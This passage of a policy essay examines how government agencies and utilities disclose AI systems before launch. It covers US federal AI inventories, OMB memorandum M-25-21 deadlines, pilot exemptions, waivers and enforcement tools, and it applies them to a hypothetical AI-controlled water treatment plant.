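The shortage is partly due to who runs the services. The federal inventory doesn't cover city utilities, and private companies supply the water in England. Scope rules also contribute, since the UK standard concentrates on decisions that affect people. Security exemptions may hide other systems. Governments may also have put AI in control of very little infrastructure so far, but readers can't tell from the registers whether that or poor reporting explains the shortage.

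Even a reader who looked for infrastructure in the British collection would have trouble, because its function filter has no category for systems that control infrastructure. The filter's labels closely resemble the United Nations' classification of government functions, which puts water supply under housing and community amenities, and transport and energy under economic affairs. If the invented plant were in England, officials following that scheme would file its AI with tools for council housing.

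The Australian government may soon hold much better information about its AI uses without publishing it. The second version of its AI policy, issued in December 2025, requires agencies to keep a register of their in-scope AI uses and assess the impact of each one. But agencies don't have to describe the register or the assessments in their public statements. Weatherall and colleagues suggest adding the use cases to those statements. This would take little extra work, since agencies have to write the register entries anyway.

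#### An entry for the invented plant

The invented utility is outside the federal inventory and may have no state or city register to join. It should still write a short entry in the form that a register would use, because other people can then collect it, as the Chilean researchers do. The full disclosure can stay on the utility's website, at an address that doesn't change. The entry should contain at least:

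- a permanent identifier, which stays the same if the system's name or supplier changes
- the date of the record, the planned date of first live use and, later, the actual date
- the software version, with links to earlier records
- the equipment the AI can change, and whether a person approves each action
- what takes over if the AI fails, and the slowest takeover in a drill
- links to the test results and the independent review

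An outsider could use the dates to check whether the utility published before launch. If the utility kept the old records, a council member could also see whether the takeover time had increased since last year.

The utility should tell people about the disclosure rather than wait for them to find the page. BritainThinks' participants were unlikely to look up an algorithm unprompted, and the study points to more active methods, such as signs, letters and local announcements. A water utility already has its customers' addresses, so it could put two sentences and a link in the next bill. It could also send the disclosure to the state's drinking-water inspector, the council and local dialysis clinics.

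## Getting disclosures out before launch

A register entry can warn people about a system only if it appears before launch, and entries in annual lists often appear too late. If a US federal agency switches on a system the day after publishing its yearly inventory, the system can run for a year before the agency has to list it.

### How late an annual inventory can be

Some real delays have been about that long. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) gives the start date of a translation tool at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Another FedScoop report covers a Palantir tool at the Justice Department.

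| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | ICE starts using AI translation in immigration interviews. The Justice Department's office for US attorneys starts using Palantir's tool to manage cases |
| 2 December 2025 | Original deadline for publishing the 2025 inventories, which the administration postponed because of a 43-day government shutdown |
| January 2026 | New deadline, on the 28th. The Justice Department lists the Palantir tool, about seven months after it went live. Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, lists the translation tool as not yet deployed |
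| 22 June 2026 | The FAA announces the contract for SMART |
| July 2026 | Homeland Security lists the translation tool as deployed, 13 months after it went live |
| August 2026 | The FBI has approved 139 AI uses, but its public inventory has 50 |
| 21 September 2026 | SMART goes live, between two annual inventories |

A lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, praised the translation tool's new entry for naming the supplier and explaining the risks. But the entry came too late for anyone ICE had interviewed through the tool in its first year.

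The FBI told FedScoop that its further approvals would appear in the next annual inventory (*FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed*, 2026). The extra 89 approvals may include tools that are not yet in use. Outsiders would need to hear about those tools at that stage to object before launch.

In June, the FAA announced that SMART would start "by the fall," FedScoop reported. The announcement gave more notice than the annual inventory guaranteed.

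### The deadline of 3 April 2026

OMB's memorandum M-25-21 gave agencies 365 days to document the minimum safeguards for their high-impact AI and required them to "safely discontinue" any use that didn't comply. Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn’t keeping up* explains that agencies could keep running existing systems in the meantime. In January, for example, FedScoop reported that ICE agents were using a face-recognition app, Mobile Fortify, while ICE was still working on its impact assessment.

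The previous memorandum had set a similar deadline. It required agencies to stop using non-compliant systems from December 2024, according to Just Security. Agencies that needed longer had until 15 October to request an extension, according to Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*. M-25-21 then replaced that memorandum and set a new deadline, so by April 2026 agencies had known roughly what to expect for two years.

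FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and described the results at 15 of them. Some agencies appear in more than one row of the table.

| Result in April 2026 | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Reported that they had complied | Labor, Veterans Affairs, NASA |
| Withdrew systems or moved them back a stage | Labor paused or ended any that fell short. Veterans Affairs moved back or retired four. NASA removed some, and State retired one pilot |
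| Still had steps incomplete or missing from the record | NASA, State, EPA |
| Reclassified systems as not high-impact | Energy, EPA |
| Listed no high-impact uses | National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration |
| Published an inventory without risk levels | General Services Administration |
| Published no update and didn't reply | Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security |

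The deadline clearly had some effect. Veterans Affairs answered all nine risk questions for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and the Labor Department stopped systems it might otherwise have left running. But agencies could overstate their compliance. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, while its own inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review.

The five departments in the last row include some of the government's heaviest users of high-impact AI. One is Transportation, whose FAA put SMART into use five months later. Homeland Security had a partial excuse, since a funding lapse had limited its operations for more than 50 days. Its July update filled in most of the missing answers, but readers still can't tell whether the safeguards existed between April and July.

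#### The FBI's nine systems

The Justice Department's record is worse. In January the FBI listed nine deployed high-impact uses, such as matching faces and tracking vehicles. None had completed the required steps, according to FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* (2026). Hansen reported in the trade publication MeriTalk that all nine lacked a finished impact assessment and that work on their fail-safes and monitoring was still in progress.

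By August the department had not published an update. The FBI's head of AI said a review board handles testing for each use in several environments, so the bureau may have done much of the work the safeguards require. But the public can't tell whether the nine systems met the safeguards, stopped running, or kept running without them.

The memorandum sets no penalty for missing the deadline, and no public account describes OMB penalising an agency for doing so. Each agency decides whether its own system complies and is responsible for switching it off if it doesn't. In April the Center for Democracy & Technology (2026) described the first year under the memorandum as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice", which seems about right.

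### When a pilot becomes a deployment

An agency can lawfully avoid the safeguards by calling its system a pilot. Langevin notes that this exemption is new in M-25-21. The pilot has to be limited in scale and duration, and the agency must keep a central record of its chief AI officer's certification.

The agency has to publish very little about a pilot. OMB's inventory form has a field for the start date but none for the end date, the pilot's size or the officer's certification. The nine risk questions don't apply to pilots. Brookings puts the share of uses not fully deployed at nearly 60%, but that figure combines pilots with systems still in development, so it doesn't show how many high-impact systems rely on the exemption.

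OMB's definitions also overlap. A pilot is a use that an agency has deployed in a "limited test or pilot capacity", and a deployed use is one that supports the agency's functions or mission. If the fictional utility let its AI set real doses for four hours a day, the use would meet both definitions.

Homeland Security's inventory shows how loosely an agency can apply the "pilot" label. ICE's tool for capturing and analysing licence plates became operational in September 2025. In July 2026 ICE moved it back to pilot status without explanation and deleted its answers about safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress". The Coast Guard's high-impact tool for spotting people in distress in the water had been operational since September 2024, but the department called it a pilot in January. The department has since retired the tool.

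An agency should treat a pilot as a deployment if any of these is true:

1. The planned end date has passed, or the agency never published one.
2. The system covers more places, people or hours than the agency announced at the start.
3. The agency has removed the staff or equipment it would need to run the service without the AI.
4. Nobody has written down what result would end the pilot.

Under the second test, SMART would have counted as a deployment no later than 10 November, when the FAA extended it from Washington to the whole country partway through the planned evaluation. The third test is probably the most important for infrastructure, because once the night operators have left, the utility can't end its pilot just by changing a setting.

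The utility should publish its disclosure before the pilot, even if the law exempts the pilot from other safeguards. At four hours a day for 60 days, the AI would set 2,880 real doses.

### Waivers

A waiver is harder to get than a pilot exemption. The chief AI officer must justify it in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system. The officer can't delegate the decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days, and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The memorandum doesn't limit how long a waiver can last.

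An agency with no waivers must say so publicly, but FedScoop found that most agencies didn't mention waivers in their inventories. The one waiver it described came from the Energy Department, which had waived the independent review for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department had also classed the tool as not high-impact, so the tool didn't need the waiver.

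Waivers are probably rare because the alternatives are easier. A waiver needs a risk assessment, a signature and a public explanation, while an agency can write "in-progress" in a spreadsheet with no explanation. A rise in waivers might be good news if it meant that agencies were explaining gaps they used to leave unexplained.

### Making publication bind

An agency under pressure to launch will often miss a publication deadline if doing so has no consequences. The table compares six ways to make agencies comply with a publication rule. Several of the cases come from outside AI, where these tools have been used for longer.

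| Tool | A real case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No legal launch without publication | US regulations generally can't take effect until 30 days after publication | Exceptions can grow |
| Funding condition | The EPA must withhold 20% of a state's drinking-water grant if the state can't make new water systems show that they are able to operate properly | The funder may not want to cut money for safe water |
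| Sign-off by a named official | M-25-21 requires a signature from the person accepting the risk | The agency doesn't have to publish the name |
| Audit | The Small Business Administration's inspector general criticised how the agency classified its AI in September 2026 | Usually comes after launch |
| Court challenge | A privacy group sued over a missing assessment for the 2020 census | The court may not let the group sue |
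| Legislative inquiry | Twelve senators questioned the FAA about AI in 2025 | The agency may not answer |

A legal bar on launching is the strongest of these, because an agency that delays publishing also delays its own launch. A city council could write a one-sentence rule that the utility may not let AI control water treatment until its disclosure has been public for 30 days. A funding condition could have a similar effect where the federal rules don't apply, which includes most American water plants. The state could withhold the last part of a grant until the disclosure is published.

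A signature costs almost nothing, and it puts more pressure on the person signing if the public can see the name.

Audits can find what an agency failed to declare. The Small Business Administration had no high-impact uses in its inventory when the April deadline passed. But its inspector general's report, which FedScoop says also called for an AI governance board, came almost six months later. GAO's earlier audit likewise examined inventories that agencies had already published.

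#### Courts and Congress

Anyone who sued a federal agency for ignoring M-25-21 would have a weak case, because under a footnote in the memorandum, it creates no rights or obligations for the public. Even a law passed by Congress may not let the public sue. A 2002 law requires agencies to assess the privacy effects of certain data collection in advance. When the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued over the missing assessment for a census citizenship question, a federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that the group had no standing to sue. A useful disclosure law would therefore have to state who can sue, which for the water plant could be any customer.

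Timing also matters in court. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that the government should have completed a full environmental study before letting the Dakota Access oil pipeline cross under a reservoir. The judge cancelled the permission and ordered the pipeline to shut down. An appeals court agreed that the study was necessary but overturned the shutdown. Judges would probably be at least as reluctant to switch off an AI system that was already running a city's water treatment.

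Legislators can ask questions before a launch. The senators who wrote to the FAA in 2025 asked whether it had enough staff familiar with its AI tools, according to Rocktown Now. They wanted answers by 11 August 2025, according to Capitol Releases, more than a year before SMART went live. But a letter doesn't compel a reply, and members of the minority party generally can't issue subpoenas on their own. These questions work best as a supplement to a publication rule, because legislators ask better ones when they have a document to read.

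#### Bills in Congress

Congress has considered stronger rules for government AI. The PREPARED for AI Act of 2024 would have required agencies to identify and test for risks before, during and after acquiring AI, according to *Senate Report 118-291*. The entry *PREPARED for AI Act* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the bill as defunct.

Two bills from the current Congress address some of the same issues. According to the American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*, the American Leadership in AI Act would require major agencies to appoint chief AI officers and publish inventories, and would provide for bans on unsafe uses. A shorter bill, H.R. 8819, would make agencies use a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress Docket's *H.R. 8819* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced and went to committee on 14 May. Neither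 the forum's summary nor the shorter bill's title mentions publication before launch.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill about companies, is much stricter about timing. It would require developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. If Congress passed all three bills, a company releasing a chatbot could have a stricter publication deadline than an agency using AI to run a dam.

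### The cost of waiting

Delay can hurt people too. If the Coast Guard's tool could spot a swimmer whom a tired lookout would miss, someone could die because of a month's delay. At the invented plant, operators chose three bad settings in 90 days of shadow running and the AI chose none, so keeping the operators in charge for another 30 days might lead to one more bad dose.

Federal agencies are already slow to adopt AI. Brookings found that a risk-averse culture, difficult procurement and rigid budgets hold them back, and warned that a pilot could be obsolete before it reached full scale. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, complained that acquisition and security checks often leave agencies with outdated technology, FedScoop reported. Having to publish a disclosure before launch could easily become one more reason to do nothing, and nobody investigates the accidents that a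 better system would have prevented.

This objection is a good reason to keep the notice period short, but a weak reason to have none. The federal budget process starts a year and a half before the money is available, so 30 days would add about a twentieth to that wait. The notice would add no time if the utility published it on day 60 of its 90-day shadow run, because the 30 days would pass while it finished a test it needed anyway. The benefit of launching early is also uncertain, because the AI did no better than the operators in replayed storms.

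An open-ended consultation would be harder to defend. The security expert Schneier proposed in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* adding a public comment period to Canada's system and requiring agencies to respond substantively before they use AI for sensitive purposes. The utility could adopt a limited version by taking comments for 14 days and answering every safety objection that a reviewer or regulator considers serious. It wouldn't have to reply individually to duplicate comments.

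The wait should also depend on the danger. The periods below are judgements, since nobody seems to have tested which length works best.

| Use | Notice before live use | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that staff have shown they can check | None, but an inventory entry by launch day | A colleague |
| Other advice, or AI that acts under supervision | 14 days | An engineer from another plant |
| AI that acts in a closed loop | 30 days | An outside expert, with a published report |
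| Emergency use | None, but a short notice within 24 hours and a full disclosure within 14 days | A named official at once, and an outside expert afterwards |

An epidemic that leaves the plant without enough operators might be a real emergency, but a supplier's deadline or a politician's promised launch date wouldn't qualify. The short notice would state what the AI controls, who authorised it and when the authority ends, which should be within 30 days. US agencies can skip the 30-day wait before a regulation takes effect if they publish a good reason, and an AI rule should also require the reason in writing.

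### From contract to launch

The hypothetical utility could fit its disclosure into work it already has to do. Day 0 is the first day the AI sets a live dose.

| When | What the utility does | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Before asking for bids | Decides that the system needs a full disclosure | The call for bids, with the blank system card |
| Contract award | Chooses the supplier | A register entry with the planned dates |
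| Before testing | Defines failure and chooses the tests | The definition and the list of tests |
| Day −90 | Starts shadow running | The start date |
| Day −30 | Completes the other tests, the fallback drills and the outside review | The full disclosure, with shadow results so far and an invitation to comment |
| Day −16 | Stops taking comments | |
| Day −2 | Finishes checking the shadow results, and the operations director signs | The latest results, the answers to serious objections and the signature |
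| Day 0 | Starts the pilot, for four hours a day | The actual start date |
| Day 60 | Ends the pilot and returns to manual dosing | The results, beside the targets set beforehand |
| Day 74 | Starts continuous use, if the pilot met its targets | An updated disclosure, 14 days earlier |

If shadow running reveals a new kind of failure after day −30, the utility should fix it and restart the 30 days. Otherwise people would have commented on a system that looked safer than it was. The return to manual dosing on day 60 takes two weeks, but it shows that the plant can still run without the AI.

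### Changes that need a new disclosure

M-25-21 sensibly defines a *significant modification* as a change to an AI system, or to the conditions in which an agency uses it, that alters the system's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. The utility could apply the same test to its disclosure by asking whether someone who relied on the old version would now be wrong about something that matters.

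| Change | What to publish |
|---|---|
| A small fix that passes the same tests | The new version number and date, on the day |
| An urgent security fix | The same, within a day of installing it |
| A retrained model | New test results, 14 days before installation |
| A new sensor, a new valve or wider dose limits | A new disclosure, 30 days before |
| A change from advice to automatic control | A new disclosure, 30 days before |
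| A new water source, or use in weather the old tests didn't cover | New test results and a new review, 30 days before |
| Fewer staff, or a slower takeover in a drill | New takeover times, before the staffing change or within a day of the drill |

The utility is most likely to overlook the last row, because the software hasn't changed and the supplier has no reason to send a notice. Suppose the utility cuts its daytime crew from two operators to one. If that operator is fixing a pump at the far end of the site when the alarm sounds, a takeover that used to take 20 minutes could take 50, but underdosed water reaches the first customer in 45. The manager who approves the new staff rota should have to run the drill again and publish the new takeover time before the rota starts.
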